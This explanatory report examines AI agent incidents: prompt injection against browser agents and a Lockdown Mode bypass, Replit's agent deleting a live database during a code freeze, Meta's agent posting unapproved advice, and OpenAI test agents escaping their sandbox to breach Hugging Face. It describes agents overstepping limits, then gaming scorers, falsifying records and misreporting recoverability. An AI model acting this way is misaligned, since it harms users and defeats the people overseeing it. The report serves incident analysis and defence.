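OpenAI says that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and aims to "continuously raise the cost of exploitation". *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) quotes outside experts who went further and called the risks "a feature not a bug". Anthropic likewise describes prompt injection as a moving target.

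Making attacks take more time and money should deter someone who sends the same crude injection to thousands of people, but it matters less to an attacker who has picked one company and can spend weeks on it. Neither vendor has published an estimate of the hours or money a successful attack now takes, so this part of the reply is plausible but unmeasured.

The other part of the response is to limit what a successful attack can do. According to Fortune (2025), Atlas launched with a logged-out mode, in which the agent worked without the user's accounts, and a Watch Mode that kept the user involved on sensitive sites. In logged-out mode, an agent fooled by a web page cannot send a resignation letter from the user's mailbox. It also cannot write the out-of-office reply, so the mode suits only tasks that need no account.

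Confirmations reduce usefulness less. For the Astra report, OpenAI measured their effect by running office and browser tasks with and without a policy that specifies when the model should stop and ask the user. The tasks have ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and they test for an agent's own mistakes, not for injections.

| Outcome | Sol without policy | Sol with policy | Astra without policy | Astra with policy |
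|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy prevented most of Sol's unauthorized transactions but did not reduce Astra's data leaks. One likely reason is that a payment is an obvious point to stop, whereas an agent can leak data in a step that looks routine. The policy is also only a set of instructions, so an injection might override it.

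Limits enforced by software can also fail. ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode restricts outside connections and switches off features such as the agent mode, so that an injection has fewer ways to send data out. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that the security firm Check Point bypassed it through a flaw in how ChatGPT displayed previews of web content. In the most serious demonstration, chat messages left the desktop app without a click from the user. According to InfoCom's *Ευπάθεια στο ChatGPT επέτρεπε παράκαμψη του lockdown mode και πιθανή υποκλοπή δεδομένων* (2026), OpenAI told Check Point on 18 September 2026 that it had removed the permissions that made this possible. Check Point tried its method again and it no longer worked. Its research documents no mass theft of real conversations. The flaw was in ordinary software,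 so OpenAI could close that route without retraining a model.

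## Replit and Meta: harm from agents with no attacker

The attacks on browser agents all depended on someone planting text for the agent to read, but the two incidents in this section involved agents in ordinary use, with no attacker. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database. In March 2026, the press reported that bad advice from an internal agent at Meta had exposed sensitive data to employees who should not have had access to it.

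### How Replit's agent deleted a live database

Replit's agent writes software that customers describe in ordinary language, a practice called vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, tried the service in July 2025. On 18 July he reported on X that the agent had deleted his app's production database, which held its live data.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change until he lifted it. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them. By his account on SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

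When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that Replit's rollback function could not restore a database and that every version of the data was gone. Both statements were false. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) quotes Lemkin's post of 19 July saying "the rollback did work", though it is unclear whether every record came back. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation already described rollback as covering database changes. According to TechTarget, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs".

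Lemkin complained that the agent had also invented data that week, written reports that hid bugs, and filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. On 20 July he posted that nobody could enforce a code freeze in an app like Replit. He added that the agent broke the freeze again seconds after that post.

Some later records get the outcome wrong. The OECD's incident monitor, which uses AI to summarize incidents from the news, refers to permanent data loss in its entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025). The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists the case as Incident 1152, "Leading to Loss of Production Data", a title that leaves out the recovery. NDTV reported that the agent had deleted an entire code base, although Masad's post mentions only data.

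These differences affect the severity grade, because anyone who relied on the agent's account would have recorded a permanent loss of a customer's live data, when a restore was available all along. Lemkin asked the agent to grade its own error, and it answered 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware. A responder can't use that number, because the agent gave no criteria and had just been wrong about whether the data could be restored. The press accounts mention no grade from Replit.

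### What Replit promised and what it delivered

On 20 July, Masad publicly said the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible" and promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. It is unclear whether Replit published the postmortem. Masad also announced product changes, and Replit has since delivered a version of each.

| Announced in July 2025 | What Replit delivered | Remaining limit |
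|---|---|---|
| Separate development and production databases | Beta in July 2025; the agent now cannot modify the production database | Changes to the database's structure still reach live data when the customer publishes |
| Better restore tools | Customers can return live data to any second of the past 7 days | Customers can shorten this period or switch it off |
| Planning-only mode | Released in September 2025 | The customer has to choose it |
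| Documentation for the agent | Access granted by 1 August 2025 | The agent can still answer wrongly |

Separating the development database from the live one matters most, because Lemkin's app had used a single database for both experiments and live data, so the agent could destroy live records while working on the app. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the separate databases as a beta release. Replit (2025) announced in December that its new database was generally available. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent works on the development database and can see live data only through a read-only copy.

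The agent can still delete live data in one way, through publishing. If it deletes a column from the development database, publishing the app deletes that column from the production database too. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a temporary copy, and waits for the customer's approval. That is a reasonable guardrail, but it depends on a customer who may have chosen vibe coding because they can't read database changes. Replit also took a long time to separate the databases for everyone. Under an older system, an app, any copy a customer made of it, and the published versions of both all shared one database. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after the deletion.

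Replit now keeps a continuous history of each production database for recovery, and customers on paid plans can add daily backups. However, its recovery instructions contradict each other. The recovery guide says that a rollback always restores the development database, while *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* says that a rollback leaves the database alone unless the customer selects it. On 1 August, Replit (2025) announced that the agent could answer questions from the company's documentation, so a contradiction like this could lead it to give another wrong answer about recovery.

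Replit (2025) introduced its planning-only mode, Plan mode, on 5 September as a way to discuss work and draw up a task list. According to Replit's *Plan Mode*, the agent does not change code or data in this mode. Build mode is still the default, and one click on "Start building" switches to it. Lemkin welcomed the idea but doubted that it would enforce a freeze. Plan mode lets the customer discuss work safely, but a freeze has to hold in every mode.

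### Meta's "Sev 1"

The Information, which saw an incident report and other internal communications, reports that a software engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyze a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. Only the engineer was supposed to see the answer, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026).

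The advice was wrong, and an employee followed it. For almost two hours, Meta employees could open company and user data they were not authorized to see. Meta graded the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level.

Meta's criteria for that level are not public, so the grade mainly shows how seriously the company took the exposure, not how much harm was proven. Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton said that "no user data was mishandled", and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that Meta found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. An incident can get a high grade without any known misuse because responders have to choose the grade before they know who opened what.

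Meta has confirmed that the incident happened and that the agent posted the reply. It has not said what the agent advised, which data the advice exposed, how many employees could see that data, or how the company looked for misuse. Outsiders therefore have only Meta's word that no one misused the data, as they had only Microsoft's for EchoLeak.

Public databases add little to the press reports. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* repeats The Verge's account, qualified with "reportedly" and "allegedly". It also dates the incident 18 March, although the press reports placed it a week before they were published. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) attributes the exposure partly to OpenClaw, an open-source agent, whereas The Information describes the tool as Meta's own and similar to OpenClaw. The OECD's entry may have merged two cases,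 since a month earlier an OpenClaw agent had deleted emails from a Meta employee's inbox without permission.

Clayton stressed that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". This is a fair correction to headlines about a rogue AI, since the agent never touched the exposed data and a person could have posted the same bad advice. But posting on a forum is also an action, and the agent took it without approval. It is harder to judge how much the missing approval mattered, because the engineer might have spotted the mistake or might have found the answer convincing and posted it anyway.

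### Sorting the causes at Replit

Knowing that Replit's agent disobeyed an order isn't enough to work out what to repair. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework that borrows from accident investigation in fields such as aviation. It treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes and sorts those causes into three kinds.

- System factors come from how developers built the agent: its training, its system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools and checks its inputs and outputs.
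- Contextual factors come from the particular situation: the task, the tools within reach and the information available.
- Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent observed its inputs, interpreted them, chose an action or carried it out. The term describes behaviour and does not assume that a model thinks as a person does.

Ezell and colleagues do not discuss Replit. Applied to the deletion, their framework gives roughly the following result.

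| Kind of factor | Likely cause | Support |
|---|---|---|
| System | The scaffolding let a destructive database command run without a check | Follows from the deletion itself |
| System | Training may have made the agent too ready to act or to give a confident answer | None beyond its behaviour |
| Contextual | Development and live data shared one database | Lemkin, and Masad's repair |
| Contextual | The agent lacked the documentation on rollback | Masad |
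| Contextual | The freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation | Lemkin |
| Cognitive | The agent misinterpreted empty query results as an emergency | The agent's own explanation |
| Cognitive | It chose a destructive command despite the freeze | Lemkin's posts |
| Cognitive | It drew a conclusion about rollback without enough information | The successful restore |

The best-supported causes are contextual, and Replit's most important repairs dealt with two of them. The shared database could also count as a system factor, because Replit designed its service that way. Ezell and colleagues accept such overlaps and advise investigators to use whichever category points to a useful repair.

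The cognitive errors are the least certain. The agent may have lost track of the freeze in a long conversation, which would be a failure of observation, or it may have had the freeze fully in view and chosen to delete the data anyway, which would be a failure of decision-making. Ezell and colleagues met the same problem with EchoLeak, where public information could not show whether Copilot failed to distinguish hidden commands from real requests or recognized the commands and complied anyway. Having the scaffolding repeat the freeze before every action could help if the agent lost track of it, but might achieve little if the agent already had it in view.

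An investigator would need evidence that Lemkin's screenshots don't contain. Ezell and colleagues divide it into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. For the Replit case, the list would look like this:

| Evidence | What the investigator would ask for | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | The full conversation with timestamps, including every freeze instruction | Whether the freeze was in force, and still in the model's input, at the moment of deletion |
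| Activity logs | The system prompt, the query results, the exact commands and the model's reasoning before each one | Whether empty results really came before the deletion |
| Activity logs | Records from the scaffolding | Whether any check ran, and whether it failed |
| System documents | The model's name and version, its settings and the changes Replit had made in recent weeks | Whether an update had altered the agent's behaviour |
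| System access | The scaffolding code and a way to run the same version again | How often the agent repeats the deletion |
| Tool information | What the database tool allowed, and whose credentials it used | Whether the agent needed write access at all |
| Tool information | The database's contents before and after, with any error messages | What the agent deleted, and how much the rollback restored |

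Replit's own restore function could make the incident harder to investigate. A rollback returns the files, the conversation and the agent's memory to an earlier point, and any new work then moves the history after that point onto a separate branch. Restoring the data should still take priority when customers are waiting for it, but someone should export the conversation before rolling back.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation begins. They acknowledge that private data in the logs and the cost of storage are obstacles. Developers would therefore keep much of the information themselves and show it to investigators on request.

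### Rules an agent is told and permissions it lacks

Lemkin's code freeze was a text instruction in the model's input, so it worked only as long as the model followed it. Lemkin says he repeated his warnings eleven times in capital letters. Repetition may make a model more likely to comply, but the freeze still depended on the model doing so.

A withheld permission, unlike an instruction, does not depend on the model's compliance. Replit's agent now cannot modify the production database, so a command to delete live records should fail whether the model has remembered the freeze, forgotten it or misread it. A policy document may word both kinds of rule the same way, as "the agent must not change live data". A team can tell them apart by asking what happens if the model tries to change live data anyway. If the team can answer only that the model has been told not to, the rule is just an instruction.

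Like the furniture maker's guardrail, a permission is also easier to test. An engineer can log in with the agent's credentials and try to delete a test table, without involving the model. But the engineer has to try every route, including publishing and connecting to any other database whose password the customer has stored in the app.

Restricting an agent's permissions can block useful work and doesn't prevent every harm. An agent that can't write to live data can't repair a fault in it, even when the customer asks. Tighter permissions also wouldn't have stopped Replit's agent from inventing 4,000 people in a test database or giving a false answer about rollback, because the agent needs to be able to create data and write replies. To address such behaviour, a company has to combine instructions to the agent with checks on its output, such as comparing the agent's report of a test with the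 test's actual result.

Replit changed both the agent's permissions and the information it receives. Separating the databases withholds a permission, while access to the documentation gives the agent better information but enforces nothing. Plan mode is harder to classify. Replit says the agent leaves code and data alone in this mode, but doesn't explain whether software blocks changes or the model is only told not to make them, so a cautious customer would test it. The restore tools fit neither category because they limit the damage after a rule has failed.

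Meta has announced no change of either kind. Software evidently did not enforce whatever rule required the engineer's approval, since the reply was posted without it. Clayton pointed instead to a footer disclaimer informing employees that the answer came from a bot. Nothing made employees heed the disclaimer, and it failed in much the same way as Lemkin's freeze. Meta could make the forum hold an agent's post until a person approves it. It could also require a second person to review any change that widens access to sensitive data. The second measure would probably help more, because it would also catch bad advice from a colleague.

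### Postmortems when the agent explains itself

A blameless postmortem gets candid accounts from people by removing the threat of punishment, but a team has no grounds to expect that promising an agent the same protection will make its explanation more accurate.

Lemkin's question to Replit's agent stated that the agent had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze. The agent replied that it had panicked on seeing empty query results and had run commands without permission, and it called this a catastrophic failure. News reports described the reply as an admission, and Lemkin's later article repeats the story about panic, with the word in quotation marks. But a language model can produce a suitable apology to such a question whether or not it has any access to the causes of its earlier behaviour.

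The agent's apology, as quoted by Fortune (2025), contains at least one doubtful detail, the claim that "I destroyed months of work in seconds". Lemkin had only started using Replit that month, and on 17 July he wrote that he was three and a half days into his latest project. The phrase might refer to earlier work on the records, but it reads more like a stock expression of regret than a statement of fact about this database. The agent had also been wrong about rollback, which was easy to check, so its account of its own reasons, which is much harder to check, deserves no more trust.

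The reasoning a model writes before it acts is better evidence than an apology written afterwards, because the earlier reasoning is not a response to an accusation. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat by skipping software tests. They also warn that such reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. Investigators can use it to identify possible causes, but they need the command log and the database to establish what happened.

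Investigators can rerun the agent instead of interviewing it. They could load a copy of the database and the conversation up to the moment before the deletion, use the same model version and settings, and let the agent continue perhaps 50 times. Then they could repeat the runs with one change, such as filling in the empty query results. If the deletions stopped, that would support the explanation that the empty results prompted the deletion. If they continued at the same rate, the explanation would look invented. An agent is easier to investigate than a person in this respect, because a person can't be put through the same events repeatedly.

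The blameless method still works for the people around the agent, and both cases show why they need it. Lemkin assumed that his test and live databases were separate, as many other customers would have. He also believed a false statement about recovery, although the documentation on rollback was public. Criticizing him would not have separated the databases for him or any other customer.

Meta's public statement, by contrast, attributes the incident to one person. Clayton said that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had "known better, or did other checks". Meta's internal report may go further than this press statement. A blameless review would also examine why a single employee's change could open the data to so many others, and why that employee's judgement was the only safeguard.

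Blaming the model also ends the inquiry too early. Statements like "the agent went rogue" or "the agent panicked" don't identify any part of the system that an engineer could repair. A postmortem can quote the agent's explanation, but should treat it as one more output that the investigators have to explain.

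## OpenAI and Hugging Face: missed warnings, containment and new rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure how well they could hack in internal cybersecurity evaluations. The agents at Replit and Meta, by contrast, were in ordinary use. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release was responsible for most of the intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, without the protections in the version customers use.

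The agents left their test environment by exploiting flaws in a software service that OpenAI ran for them. They then combined credentials they had found exposed online with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 of its production servers. They copied some private data and four private code repositories.

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this behaviour in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. Each time, someone had to judge how serious it was, and the agents either kept running or soon resumed.

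### What the accounts can confirm

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August is the fullest source. It includes a table of events timed to the minute but doesn't grade their severity, so readers can only infer each grade from what staff did next.

Hugging Face published its first account on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and a detailed timeline later that month. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline's count of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which fits OpenAI's dates. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had reached five datasets of solutions to cybersecurity tests. In its review, Hugging Face found no effect on customers' data.

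The third account comes from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study risks from advanced AI. Three of their researchers spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The researchers did not examine OpenAI's response and had not seen its report, so their work is evidence of the intrusion's scale but does not corroborate OpenAI's account of who saw which warning.

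METR also corrected a common explanation of the agents' motive. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were looking for solutions to ExploitGym, the evaluation they were taking. METR found that the agents could already produce the answers and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could make a cheated answer look legitimate. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the report, OpenAI agrees and adds that its scorer never made the check the agents were trying to evade. Because the agents could already produce the answers, hiding them better would not have removed the motive.

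### Warnings in May and June

OpenAI's agents installed software through an internal copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent tried to reach the internet through this service and failed. On 12 May, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became what OpenAI calls a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, partly using information from the board. On 26 May, agents in another research project used exposed credentials to create content on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion.

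Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and several cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI doesn't mention a grade or say whether the team opened an incident. The forbidden internet access broke a boundary, so it was already an incident. Grading it as one could have led security staff to check whether agents in other training runs were doing the same. It might also have affected the model itself, because the agents that rebuilt the message board in July had been trained while the first board and the internet route were open.

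The next warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board and to move through the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

That advice amounted to a low severity grade, and OpenAI does not explain it. ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so the responders may have thought some of the scanning was part of the exercise. But the previous evening, agents had gained administrator rights over the package service and created two accounts for themselves. The responders apparently missed this, since OpenAI describes finding an unauthorized account only on 5 July. A higher grade would probably have prompted a search of the service. If the run had been stopped then, it would also have ended before 29 June, when agents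 first ran their own code inside the service.

### The July shutdown and restart

Heavy use by the agents made the package service unavailable late on 4 July. On 5 July responders investigated, found the unauthorized account and other changes, and opened a security incident, the first event that OpenAI records as one. By then agents had held administrator rights for almost nine days, and staff removed their access to the service only after it had stopped working.

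OpenAI took the service offline, preserved its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials. It also blocked the routes the agents had used, and had a rebuilt version of the service online about five and a half hours after opening the incident. It reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI had treated the event as a break-in at one service. According to its report, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. On-call staff had traced the June alert to that board eight days earlier, but their finding did not reach those leaders. The rebuild deleted the board only as a side effect.

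Grading the agents' behaviour as well as the damage to the service could have delayed the restart until someone had worked out why the agents attacked the service and whether they would try again. OpenAI does not say who approved the restart or what tests came first. Its table lists three failed attempts to reach the internet on 6 July, so the repair may have seemed to work. But the policy hardening had blocked the known failure but not others like it, and just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents got out by another route.

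### The intrusion and its late discovery

Agents set up a new message board on 8 July, and more of them found it as OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. On 10 July one agent posted 14 working credentials for Hugging Face accounts. The intrusion began early on Saturday 11 July. In less than 13 hours the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level control of several groups of servers.

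OpenAI lists no alert of its own for these days. Hugging Face's tools produced warnings, but according to noze nobody raised their criticality as they should have, so the company did not connect them during the attack. Hugging Face cut off the agents' network access on 13 July. Grades that were too low had therefore slowed the victim's response as well as OpenAI's. Hugging Face writes in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a high-severity signal now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

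Hugging Face also tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the attack logs, but the models' guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and reports that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Few response plans cover this problem, and Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

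On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI's agents were still active inside its research network. A monitoring tool raised an alert about them at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

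The two companies discovered the connection almost by accident. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realized that both companies were investigating the same incident. (By OpenAI's account, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials.) OpenAI told Hugging Face about the connection that day, a week after the intrusion ended, and disclosed it publicly on 21 July.

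In that announcement, OpenAI called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident". A week later, it said it had found no other activity of comparable severity or scale. These statements are the closest thing to a published severity grade, but they do not correspond to a defined level with a required response.

### Why stopping one run was not enough

OpenAI spent ten days on containment after it began to stop the evaluation runs.

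| Date | What OpenAI did | What this cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July | Began stopping active ExploitGym runs | Agents at work on the evaluation |
| 20 July | Removed 22 administrator accounts and 6 running workloads that agents had created | Ways back into the systems |
| 20 July | Disabled 311 storage areas that agents used for messages | The message board |
| 20 July | Blocked ExploitGym from launching | New agents with the same tasks |
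| 20 July | Initially denied all outbound network access from the research environment, and blocked its access to the package service | Routes to the internet |
| From 20 July | Rebuilt the affected servers, database and storage | Hidden changes |
| By 23 July | Reported all workloads of the research model's family shut down, and locked its weights | The models themselves |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it | Related models |
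| 29 July | Shut down another saved version that it had overlooked | A remaining copy |

Containing a single run was not enough because the agents' work outlasted it. Agents passed discoveries from one batch to the next through the board, so an agent that started on 11 July could use credentials that another had found a day earlier. On 19 July, agents using a different research model in a separate run found signing keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the package service, and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the original run would not have prevented this, nor would deleting one administrator account, since the keys let the agents create another.

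The agents had also left credentials and other files in a third party's account on a service outside OpenAI, and only Hugging Face could revoke access to its own systems. To contain this part of the incident, OpenAI had to find the affected companies and tell them what to change.

The last reason is the model's training. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings increasingly often during one training run that contributed to the research model, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. For example, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a full reward. A model trained this way may look for similar shortcuts in any environment, including a freshly rebuilt one. OpenAI therefore had to withdraw the model and related models as well as clean the servers. The version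 it found on 29 July shows how hard it is to account for every copy.

These measures also stopped legitimate research. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and safety work. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold, while it used smaller runs to test the models' behaviour and the new safeguards. Some other research was slowly resuming.

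### New rules for alerts, pauses and restarts

Many of OpenAI's new rules depend on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software flags signs of misbehaviour in a model's actions and in the reasoning it writes as it works. OpenAI already monitored much of its training and internal coding this way, but not the evaluations in which the incident happened.

| Rule | What OpenAI announced | Status on 26 August 2026 |
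|---|---|---|
| Required monitoring | Monitors cover all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above use tools | In force |
| Notification | Security and research staff receive a notice within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light | A goal, with the alert system running |
| Pausing | For the most severe alerts, staff pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false | In force as an expectation |
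| Severity triggers | Certain behaviours require escalation, with a set response for each severity level | In development, no levels published |
| Decision rights | The response plan specifies who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart | In progress, no roles published |
| Training thresholds | Severity determines whether OpenAI contains a problem at once, corrects it during training or corrects it before the next run | In progress, no thresholds published |
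| Halting by type | Responders can stop every evaluation of one kind, or every one that uses a certain agent | In development |
| Automatic shutdown | Software ends an evaluation if nobody answers the alert | In development |

The triggers will cover attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorized coordination between agents, and circumvention of another company's security controls. Because attempts count, a near-miss such as the failed attempt on 8 May could lead to escalation. The triggers are also based on how agents behave. A CVSS score for the flaw in the package service would have helped OpenAI decide how soon to patch it, but would not have reflected the agents' tendency to look for another flaw.

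When staff are unsure whether there is a problem, the pausing rule requires work to stop unless someone can show that there is none. Under an ordinary alert, work would continue until a problem was shown. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that unresolved problems will automatically pause the work, but under OpenAI's text, people are expected to pause it. Fully automatic shutdown for severe cases is a longer-term aim.

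Decision rights are meant to settle who can stop a run and who can approve or refuse a restart. On-call staff advised against stopping the June run, but OpenAI's account of June and July does not make clear whether they could have ordered a stop themselves, or who could have refused the restart on 7 July. Until OpenAI publishes the roles, outsiders cannot tell whether the person who approves a restart also has an interest in finishing the evaluation on time.

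The training thresholds apply even earlier. If the rate of probing rises during a training run, someone should have to intervene before the finished model is evaluated. OpenAI also intends to reward models for reporting that a task is broken, or for stopping safely. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Removing impossible tasks would help too, but METR notes that the evaluation's developers cannot always tell which ones these are.

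### The new rules applied to the old alerts

If the pausing rule had been in force on 27 June, and the alert had counted among the most severe, on-call staff could not have made the choice they did. They had confirmed that the alert was real, so they could not have dismissed it as false, and the agents' coordination and movement through the network both resemble the planned triggers. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the alert would have counted among the most severe, because the company has published no severity levels.

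The rule also looks useful for 19 July. Thirty minutes after the alert was 12:33 UTC, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. But the alert concerned unusual use of the package service's accounts, and staff connected it to ExploitGym only later. At 12:33 they might have known to pause something without knowing what. The ability to halt evaluations by type would help, but OpenAI was still building it on 26 August.

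The intrusion on 11 July is a harder case. The notice could take up to 30 minutes and clearing the alert another 30, so a response could take an hour. According to OpenAI's table, the agents extracted the first secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC and posted them on the message board 26 minutes later, at 05:04. A response after an hour would still have prevented most of what followed, including the administrator access, but other agents would already have had the credentials. To prevent that, OpenAI would have needed a guardrail that blocked the action or an alert at an earlier step.

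The rules could also fail by producing too many alerts. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments, and agents told to hack will set off many hacking alerts. If most are false, responders may learn to clear them quickly, or managers may raise the alert threshold. A trigger based on what an agent attacks should work better than one based on hacking in general, because agents are expected to attack their assigned targets but not the package service. OpenAI has not published how often its monitors page staff or how many of those alerts are false.

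### OpenAI's claims about its safeguards

OpenAI makes two claims about how its safeguards would have performed. It bases both on tests it ran after the event, and METR and Redwood did not set out to verify the claims.

OpenAI's first claim is that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents often wrote down what they were doing. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and then carried on. OpenAI also says the agents were highly explicit about trying to deceive the scorer.

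However, OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to detect exactly these behaviours after studying the incident. If the deployed monitor includes those improvements, catching the same incident suggests that it would catch a repeat, but is only weak evidence that it would catch a new kind of misbehaviour.

The agents also tried to falsify their own records. METR found successful falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. All were small, with an agent making one command look like another. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Both could be correct if the monitors use a different record from the transcripts METR examined, but a company that relies on such monitoring would need to be certain that they do.

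A page slightly more than a day before the agents extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face would have protected Hugging Face, but it would have come too late for a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. The agents had reached the internet more than three days before the extraction and run code in that customer's application about 44 hours before it. A page also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the on-call staff had an accurate alert and let the run continue.

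The second claim is that production safeguards sharply reduce the behaviour. In a new test based on ExploitGym, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the harness and system prompt it uses in production. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and doesn't give the underlying rates or the number of runs. It refers to the ChatGPT harness in one passage of the report and the Codex harness in another.

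Even a hundredfold drop leaves some risk when a company runs so many agents. By simple division, about 7 of the 700 attackers would have remained, and it took only one agent to find and share the 14 credentials. The real effect could be larger or smaller, because agents recruited one another and a smaller group might never have formed. The system prompt is also only an instruction, like Lemkin's code freeze at Replit. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents in July. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the production safeguards and how much reflects a poor prompt in the evaluation.

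OpenAI also ran its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions, on some of the agents' recorded runs. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. This supports OpenAI's statement that customers' agents have protections these agents lacked. Auto-review does less to make evaluations safe, because OpenAI removes some safeguards to learn what a model can do without them. The test environment itself then has to contain the agents.

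### The critics and the argument from hindsight

Tom's Hardware reported that security researchers disagreed over whether the incident mainly showed the models' ability or a failure by OpenAI. Before the technical report came out, thezvi's *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* called the incident "a colossal failure of supervision and procedure", but gave OpenAI some credit for disclosing it promptly once it knew. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked for the details of the hack to be made public. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence.

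The report led to sharper criticism of OpenAI. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes two of the security firm's faculty members. Jake Williams argues that OpenAI's security team knew agents were exploiting the package service and still did not add enough monitoring to detect the next attempt. He calls this failure "nothing short of negligence". Jessica Hebenstreit thinks the details make OpenAI look worse because they show how many controls were missing. She also criticizes the company for giving other defenders little practical advice.

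OpenAI replies that the signals are easier to read now. According to the technical report, some of them, in hindsight, "could have triggered an earlier response". The same sentence in the accompanying OpenAI post uses "should have", which is a stronger admission. OpenAI also acknowledges in the post that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

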